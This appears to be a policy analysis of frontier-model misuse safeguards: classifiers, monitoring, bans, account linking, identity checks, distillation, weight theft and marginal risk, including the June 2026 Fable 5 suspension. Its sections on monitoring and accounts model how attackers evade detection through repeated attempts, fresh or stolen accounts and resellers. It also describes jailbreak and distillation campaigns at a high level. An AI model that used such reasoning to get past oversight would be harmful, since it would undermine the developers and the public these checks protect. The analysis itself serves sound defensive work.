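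If Fable 5.2 is as robust as its predecessor, strong safeguards are becoming much less of a burden on legitimate users. This could also help with the weakest-model problem. A company that blocks many harmless requests risks losing customers to rivals that block fewer, which gives those rivals a reason to keep their safeguards weak. If a good classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, a company has less to gain by going without one.

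## Monitoring, bans and identity checks

Classifiers must assess an exchange while the user waits. A developer that keeps its traffic can spend longer examining the exchanges they let through. It can look for patterns across many requests, identify accounts that belong to the same person, and warn, restrict or ban the people behind them. It can also report serious cases to the authorities and retrain a classifier against a technique it has discovered, as Anthropic did before restoring Fable 5 in July.

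Some misuse is visible only when many requests are viewed together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Any one of them may look like odd phrasing, but hundreds from one account are obviously an attack. Many steps in espionage and extortion campaigns can also pass for ordinary IT work until someone sees them together.

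Monitoring, bans and identity checks don't work against a person running an open-weight model on private hardware, because nobody else sees the requests and there is no account to ban.

### How monitoring and jailbreak resistance combine

Monitoring makes a jailbreak that takes many attempts much riskier for the attacker than one that takes few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt on a closed model has a 2% chance of exposing the account, independent of earlier attempts. The chance of staying unexposed for n attempts is then 0.98 to the power of n. About 82% of attackers would complete a 10-attempt jailbreak unexposed, compared with about 1.8% for a 200-attempt jailbreak.

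An attacker's risk of exposure depends roughly on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of exposure on each, which is 4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs therefore helps a developer about as much as doubling the chance of noticing each attempt. But a robust classifier gives little protection if attackers can keep trying indefinitely without being noticed, and even good monitoring usually catches an attacker too late if they need only three attempts.

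The same calculation makes the weaker closed models look somewhat safer than their low jailbreak costs suggest. FAR.AI's random search would take more than 600 harmful requests to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If the developer is watching for these attackers and has just a 0.5% chance of noticing each request, it would catch about 95% of those who search this way from a single account.

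Sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier to detect. Suppose ten people each use the same one ten times. Each person has an 82% chance of escaping notice, but the chance that all 100 uses go unnoticed is only 13%. Once the developer notices one use, it can try to block the technique for everyone. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret and uses it rarely is much harder to catch.

Real attempts vary more than this. An account that keeps probing draws more suspicion and is more likely to be caught, while a skilled attacker can make each attempt less conspicuous than a beginner could.

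### Fresh accounts and linked accounts

A banned attacker can open another account, but the calculation so far has treated exposure as the end of the attack. In the 200-attempt example, the developer would expose the attacker four times on average. If a replacement account costs $20, the attacker would spend about $80 on replacements and still finish. Attackers can evidently open accounts in bulk, since Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation operations that use thousands of fake ones.

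The developer can restore much of the protection by linking accounts, such as those that share a payment method or send nearly identical prompts. The table shows the effect when exposing one account gives the developer some chance of finding all the attacker's other accounts and ending the operation. The chance of exposure is still 2%, and the attacker can open as many accounts as needed.

| Chance that one exposed account leads to all the others | Attackers who finish a 200-attempt jailbreak | Attackers who finish a 10-attempt jailbreak |
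|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 67% | 98% |
| 25% | 37% | 95% |
| 50% | 13% | 90% |
| 100% | 1.8% | 82% |

Linking can be useful against a slow jailbreak even if it isn't very reliable, since a developer that succeeds at it half the time stops nearly nine in ten attackers. If the jailbreak is quick, even perfect linking stops fewer than one in five. Monitoring can therefore add a lot to a strong classifier but can't replace it.

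### Storing traffic and the cost to privacy

A developer needs stored traffic to link accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then immediately discarding it isn't enough. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, including traffic through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models under this rule.

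By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

A 30-day window limits the patterns Anthropic can see. An attacker who made one attempt a day would never have more than about 30 unflagged attempts in storage. But at that rate, 200 attempts would take more than six months, near the top of AISI's range for the cyber lag. An attacker that patient could often get the same ability by waiting for the next open model.

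The rule mainly affected businesses, because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Many companies had negotiated zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. This was a serious problem for banks, law firms and drug companies, which have some documents that only specially cleared staff may read.

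Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), lets a customer keep the stored data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to see the conversations. OpenAI has announced a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing, which monitors business traffic without retaining prompts and answers.

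EFS should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen login, because the bank wants to catch the thief too. It offers less protection if the person who receives the warning is involved in the misuse. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether EFS can connect suspicious activity at one customer with activity at another, which is how it would catch an attacker who had broken into several companies.

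EFS was still not generally available in early December. In the meantime, Anthropic allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The classifiers still screen this traffic, but Anthropic can't search it later for patterns. The risk is probably small because these customers are mostly large, well-known organisations, although they are attractive targets for thieves.

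### Identity checks and trusted access

If a developer can't link accounts, it can make them harder to replace. Suppose the attacker in the 200-attempt example needs a separate verified identity for every account. The chance of finishing is still 1.8% with one identity, but rises to 9% with two and 63% with five. Verification also makes getting caught riskier for the attacker, because the developer can give the authorities a name.

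Anthropic and OpenAI use identity checks mainly to decide who may use their models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers since October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or business verification | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
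| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of security work, background checks on staff | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or organisation review | Defensive work, mostly with older or smaller models |
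| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its intended use | Authorised security assessments, vulnerability research |

Through Anthropic's Defense Access tier, an independent researcher with a passport can get a version of Mythos 5.2, the company's strongest model, with somewhat looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Daybreak Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

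OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government ID and signals about the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona runs the verification. Approved individuals also need a physical security key, so no one can log in with a stolen password alone. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys (the codes that let software use a model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys.

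A parallel Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos-class models with safeguards suited to professional biology. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by August.

Trusted access also creates new risks. In TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks beyond those of normal use. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to compensate with closer supervision. Anthropic normally requires participants in its cyber programme to accept data retention, and every tier bans some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

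These checks cover only people who ask for looser safeguards. Someone trying to jailbreak the public version of Fable 5.2 doesn't have to apply, so their supply of new accounts still depends on how hard it is to open an ordinary one.

### What the ban figures show

Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In July 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of that year, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

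The ban total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. One person running a thousand fake accounts could add a thousand bans. The increase could also come from better detection or more users, so it doesn't show that dangerous misuse rose eightfold.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two-thirds of them (560) had used AI to write malware. Anthropic banned more than two million accounts in 2025, so malicious hackers appear to be a tiny share of banned users, unless Anthropic left many similar accounts out of the analysis.

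Neither figure is a detection rate, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. A company could estimate the rate by having testers attack its service from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and recording how many were caught and how quickly. Speed matters because in one case described in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the attackers had taken citizens' records from a government agency before they were detected.

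### Stolen, resold and misidentified accounts

An attacker who steals an account also gets its owner's good reputation. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. The security firm Sophos (2026) finds that criminals now target the credentials connected to companies' AI services. Accounts with trusted access are the most valuable to steal because they have fewer safeguards.

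A reseller can buy access in its own name and pass on requests from many customers, so the developer sees a mixture of uses under one account. This makes it harder to link an attacker's requests, and a ban hurts the reseller more than the attacker, who can move to another seller. OpenAI forbids Daybreak participants from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders, but the rule works only if OpenAI can detect the reselling.

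Legitimate intermediaries raise some of the same difficulties. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike use the company's cyber models on behalf of clients. The firms keep control of the model, and safeguards can include logging and human oversight. Anthropic also approves some security firms to use its models for clients, provided the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. This keeps unvetted people away from the model, but the developer has to rely on the firm to know who its clients are.

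Monitoring can also be weaker on a partner's platform. Anthropic's cyber programme, which gives its members looser cyber safeguards, normally requires human review of automated safety flags, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support this. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock users only if their organisation has an exemption from data retention, which means Anthropic has agreed not to keep their traffic.

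Identity checks can fail too. OpenAI's support page says the company removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. IT Brew (2025) quoted an analyst who criticised an earlier OpenAI check for verifying organisations but not the individuals using its models. Anthropic's programme partly shares this gap, because it verifies the organisation and the person applying but relies on the organisation to vouch for things such as background checks on its staff.

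The US government's June 2026 order to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, exposed a more basic limit. An internet address may show roughly where a user is, and a payment card may show a billing address, but neither reveals citizenship. When a company builds a product on Claude, Anthropic may see only that company's API key. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Anthropic could not apply the order at the time, so it disabled the models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

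A passport check could solve that problem, but requiring one from every user would burden hundreds of millions of people only to hinder a few attackers, some of whom could use a stolen identity or pay someone else to apply. Checking only those who want access to the most dangerous abilities seems much better, provided that the classifiers keep those abilities away from everyone else.

### Attackers who avoid monitored models

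Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams will monitor and block them. They can instead take an open model that is only a few months behind, remove its safety training and fine-tune it for hacking. Saxe concludes that developers should make their best cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, so that defenders can use the best tools.

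This is his judgement, and he gives no data on which models attackers choose. The 832 banned accounts show that some attackers use a monitored model, though these may be the more careless attackers.

If Saxe is right, whether monitoring succeeds depends on what attackers can do with the models they switch to. While the best unprotected model is less capable than an attack requires (O < T), an attacker who leaves a closed model loses that capability, so scaring them off prevents harm as surely as a ban would. Once open models reach T, the attacker can do the same damage with one of them, and the closed developer has lost its chance to detect the attacker.

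On the evidence so far, monitoring probably still prevents some harm in biology and in long attacks on well-defended networks. For building software exploits, it now mostly moves attackers to open models. Saxe's description of hacking, written in July before GLM-5.3 came out, has become more accurate since. Moving attackers to open models still helps somewhat if those models fail more often, but it helps less when attackers can retry cheaply and without being monitored.

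His proposal to rely on monitoring instead of restriction also suits hacking better than biology, where a trained attacker who needs only ten answers would probably get them before anyone noticed.

Ban figures can't show how many attackers are moving from closed models to open ones. If Anthropic banned half as many malicious hackers next year, the cause could be fewer attacks, better evasion or a move to open models. To tell these apart, investigators would need evidence from the attacks themselves, such as captured tools that reveal which model the attacker used.

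## How closed capabilities reach unprotected models

Deterring an attacker from using a closed model prevents harm only while the model's abilities stay behind its safeguards. A rival developer can copy some of those abilities by distillation, and a thief could take all of them by stealing the weights. Attackers can also use closed and open models together, so measuring each kind separately may understate the danger.

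### How distillation transfers ability

A developer that distils a model trains a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The developer can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which requires access to the teacher's inner workings, or train it on text the teacher has written. A company that can reach Claude or GPT only through a paid service has to rely mainly on the text. It sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers and trains the student to predict them.

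The answers are most useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, because the student then learns the steps as well as the result. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that training sets of this kind have contained about a million prompts with good answers. At Fable 5's launch price, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost $500,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

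After that, the student model's developer still has to generate and filter more data, then put the model through a long stage of training that rewards it for completing tasks. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because this later stage now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a developer that protects only its newest model may not prevent much copying.

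He expects distillation to help most when the student model is new to a field where closed models are far ahead, because a first set of good answers gives it a starting point. Building software exploits was such a field in mid-2026, so it matters whether closed models provide those answers.

### The reported campaigns

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

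Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so Anthropic can't recognise such a campaign from the usage of individual accounts. It has to link thousands of accounts that send similar requests, and the operators replace the accounts it bans.

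Fable 5 has a classifier for distillation, as well as ones for cybersecurity and biology. When it flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a model trained on the answers learns from a weaker model. Anthropic tells users when this happens, which lets a distiller discard those answers or try another account. In September, US security agencies suggested that developers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that honest customers flagged by mistake would unknowingly get worse answers. Anthropic had already tried such secrecy with requests about building rival models, but soon dropped it.

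### What is alleged about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made that suggestion in a joint advisory on 8 September, where they accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They also accused Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

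Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security firm Graphistry had already suspected that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited how soon Chinese models come out after American ones, presumably because this leaves little time for copying. After the advisory, the ministry again said the accusations had no factual or legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

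The ministry's argument about timing is good in the case of Fable 5. The model was on general sale for about three days in June and roughly two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 came out a week after Fable 5's launch. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on either model. It is harder to rule out that Moonshot used Fable 5 late in Kimi K3's development, since Anthropic once saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But a few weeks would have left little time to train on Fable 5's outputs.

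The timing doesn't rule out that the companies used older models, which had been available for months. The evidence that large-scale extraction took place is fairly strong, because developers can see who is sending them suspicious requests. There is much weaker evidence about how much extraction improved the resulting models. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but it competes with these companies and uses the claim to argue for chip export controls. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

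### Whether the most dangerous abilities come across

The three distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly sought widely useful skills, such as reasoning, coding and tool use, and their listed targets did not include hacking or biology. Distilled models may also learn common skills better than rare ones. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a LessWrong post, argues that these models do well on benchmarks and familiar tasks but worse on unusual ones, so their test scores make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

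Kimi K3 fits this description, since it did well on general benchmarks but never gained full control of the target on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers are the reason. If these classifiers block advanced hacking requests, answers collected from Claude will contain little about exploits. On this view, safeguards meant to stop attackers also keep dangerous abilities out of rival models.

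This is The Decoder's own inference, and Kimi K3's results have other possible explanations. Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests, so a distiller could have collected its answers on exploits. But it came out in February, before closed models made their big advances in exploit-building, so training on its answers would have helped less. Kimi K3 may have been weak at exploits simply because Moonshot hadn't trained it much on them.

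The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that classifiers can block one way of acquiring the ability while leaving another open. Z.ai attributes that model's gains to practice in simulated workspaces. This training requires a model that can already code and plan well, and distillation can improve both skills. The copied skills may be harmless in themselves but still make it easier to train a model in dangerous ones.

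Biology should be harder than hacking to learn through automatically graded practice. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can practise thousands of times, but checking a laboratory procedure takes a laboratory and often days of work. A developer without good biology examples from a stronger model would therefore have fewer ways to make up for the lack. Classifiers that keep dangerous biology out of distillation data may therefore delay open models for longer than the equivalent cyber classifiers do, though nobody appears to have tested this.

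### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights immediately gets its full ability, because the classifiers and monitoring stay behind and the thief can train away the refusals, as with any open-weight model. Trusted access doesn't protect against theft either, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights.

How far a stolen model spreads depends on who stole it. A government would probably keep the model to itself, which would increase the government's abilities without helping other attackers. Criminals might sell or publish it. Even a government's copy could spread later through a sale, a leak or poor security.

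Companies' security is usually rated on a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. Security Level 3 (SL3) should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the top level, SL5, could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman assessed four developers' security claims. He thought their models at the time needed SL3 security, because criminals might steal the weights and spread them.

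| Developer | Its claim in August 2025 | Stein-Perlman's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals | Adequate if true, but excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Had implemented SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | Secure against motivated non-state attackers | Very implausible |

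Anthropic's exception covered insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman objected that an outsider can often hack an insider, so a company vulnerable to many of its staff is also vulnerable to many outsiders.

Security may have improved since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would protect against most criminals but not against states. It also describes how an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. The group used the model but did not take the weights. Even so, the incident shows that a partner can be the weak point in a developer's security.

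### Using closed and open models together

Research has found risk in combining a safeguarded model with an unprotected one. This complicates the condition for closed models to be the binding case, which assumed that an attacker has only the larger of O (from the best unprotected model) and S (from closed models, despite their safeguards). If O and S add together, the attacker might reach the required level, T, even though each is below it.

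Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs an ability of 100, the best open model offers 80, and an attacker can get 60 from closed models. Neither is enough alone, but if using both raises the attacker to 105, the attack becomes possible. Reducing what the attacker can get from closed models could prevent it, but so could making the open model less capable at the dangerous task. The risk then depends on open models too, even if only closed models are above the threshold.

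Better open models would also make closed models' safeguards harder to get right. An answer that was harmless last year might now be enough to help someone with a stronger open model cause harm. A developer therefore has to test what its model adds for a person who already has the best unprotected one, because testing the two models separately could miss the danger.

### Stein-Perlman's case for other priorities

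Until about May 2025, the leading companies said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. They then began to say that their strongest models might give dangerous help in biology but were safe to release because of safeguards. Stein-Perlman calls these safeguards "load-bearing" because their failure could now lead directly to harm.

Even so, he considers misuse through a company's service a relatively small problem. He thinks developers largely know how to prevent it and only have to stop their models from adding to what people can get from open, stolen or poorly protected ones. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering the models widely. He worries more about misaligned models and states stealing weights, which he thinks developers are much less prepared for. If a state could immediately steal a model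 that greatly speeds up AI research, a developer that slowed down for safety would risk losing its lead.

Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can withdraw a model quickly, which supports part of his argument. But withdrawal helps only if the warning comes before the catastrophe. There will probably be many smaller hacking incidents first, but in biology the first clear sign could be an attack.

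Not every company protects its models, even when the methods are known. Almost a year after Stein-Perlman wrote, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Persuading such companies to catch up could reduce risk with little effort, and blocking dangerous answers may also limit what rivals can learn by distillation.

Stein-Perlman is probably right that misalignment and security against states are the harder problems. Neither classifiers nor user bans would stop a misaligned model during internal use. But he is too relaxed about biology, where companies may not get the warning his argument relies on.

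### Which leaks shorten the lag and which end it

Distillation shortens the lag but doesn't eliminate it, because a rival still has to wait until it can query the closed model and then train its own. No one has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Better defences against it reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, so it evidently matters to at least one leading open developer. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploit-building within about four months, even though Mythos Preview was never on general sale. Stopping distillation completely might therefore lengthen the lag by less than Anthropic's account implies.

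Using a closed model and an open model together can end the protected period sooner, even if no ability transfers between them, because the open model no longer has to reach the threshold alone.

If someone stole a model's weights and published them, the lag would end at once for everyone with the hardware to run the model. This could happen even before the developer released the model. Suppose four companies have models above the threshold, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of losing its weights to someone who publishes them. The chance of at least one such theft is about 8% over a five-month lag and 19% over a year. Measures that lengthen the lag, such as chip controls, therefore make security against theft more important.

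A leak could also lead other companies to relax their safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both let them lower their requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than that developer, and Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. Those clauses concerned rival developers, but the same reasoning would apply to a stolen model that anyone could download.

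## Counting only what a jailbreak adds

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A developer appeals to it when it says it adds little to a risk because others have already released something similar. The idea also applies to jailbreaks. Getting past a closed model's safeguards creates new danger only if the attacker can then get something from the model that open models, search engines and ordinary hacking tools don't provide.

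### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to clarify a dispute about open-weight models. Some researchers had found that these models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Others pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. Both were right, but neither observation settled how much easier the models made an attack.

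To find out, Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

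They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The six could still have been right about the danger, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased it.

Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models had clearly made it easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and then share it. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model for this purpose.

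The second verdict is out of date. It rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and since then researchers have used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox. The method is still sound, but it needs to be reapplied whenever models improve.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same test. Its voluntary guidelines cover only the additional or novel risk a model introduces. NIST advises developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models, and to revise the estimate when circumstances change. The document is a second public draft that was open for comment until March 2025, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

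### The same test for a jailbroken model

Kapoor and colleagues mainly compared a world with open models to one without them. The baseline for a jailbreak of a closed model should include open models, because an attacker can use them whether or not the jailbreak works.

Let H(x) be the harm an attacker can expect to do with a model of ability x. Before the jailbreak, the attacker can use either the best unprotected model (O) or whatever closed models will provide despite their safeguards (S). If the jailbreak raises S to a new level, J, the harm it adds is

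H(the larger of O and J) − H(the larger of O and S).

If J is no higher than O, the result is zero, because the attacker could have done as well with an open model. If the harm needs a minimum ability, T, that the attacker couldn't reach before, the jailbreak matters only when O < T ≤ J. This is the condition for closed models to be the binding case, but with the ability the jailbreak unlocks instead of the model's full ability. Both conditions ignore what an attacker could gain by combining the open and closed models.

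In the ExploitBench tests of July 2026, for example, the difference was large. A jailbreak that unlocked the leading closed models' full ability would have given an attacker complete exploits on about 49% of the tasks, where Kimi K3 gave none.

Mythos 5's lead on ExploitBench's overall score shrank within weeks, from 46 points over Kimi K3 in July to 24 points over GLM-5.3 in August. By this rough measure, a jailbreak that fully unlocked Mythos 5 would have added about half as much in August as in July, even if neither the jailbreak nor Mythos 5 had changed.

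Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5 should block. It wants the classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. If many models can find a flaw, the company thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it, because defenders gain more than attackers. A request that Fable 5 should block today could therefore become acceptable once open models catch up.

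This rule is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure whether another model would have found a flaw until someone has found the flaw and tried the other model. That is one reason for the safety margin, which blocks many requests whose answers would probably add nothing.

### Amazon's report and the suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in June 2026 was largely about how much a jailbreak had added. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

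On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter personally. One unnamed source said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it was unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

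The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate before resorting to export controls. White House adviser David Sacks said the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details.

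At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use them, including citizens of allied countries, US residents and its own employees. It couldn't separate those users from the rest, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

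The government's main reason was that Mythos-class models were more dangerous than their rivals. An official told Axios that other models didn't count as national security threats because none exceeded Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could prepare its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company should have fixed the problem or paused access.

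There may have been another reason. Nolan describes a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and tested this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

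The comparison with Kimi K2.7 matters most because that model belongs to an open-weight series. If an attacker could get the same demonstration from a model with no enforceable safeguards, getting it from Fable 5 added almost nothing.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that defence can't keep up with attack unless AI models answer them.

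The published evidence favours Anthropic on this bypass, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many attempts the other models needed or how much guidance they got. A model that finds a flaw once in 20 tries is less useful than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, and the same technique might have unlocked more if they had kept going.

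The government had a reasonable point about Mythos-class models. When a model is well ahead of its rivals, any bypass deserves quick investigation, because one that gave access to the model's full ability would add a great deal to what people could already do with rival models. But the model's lead doesn't show that this bypass gave that access.

Other jailbreaks appear to have been more serious. AISI's testers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours. Neither discovery led to an export-control order, so the government doesn't seem to have had a consistent way of judging how much a jailbreak added.

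On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

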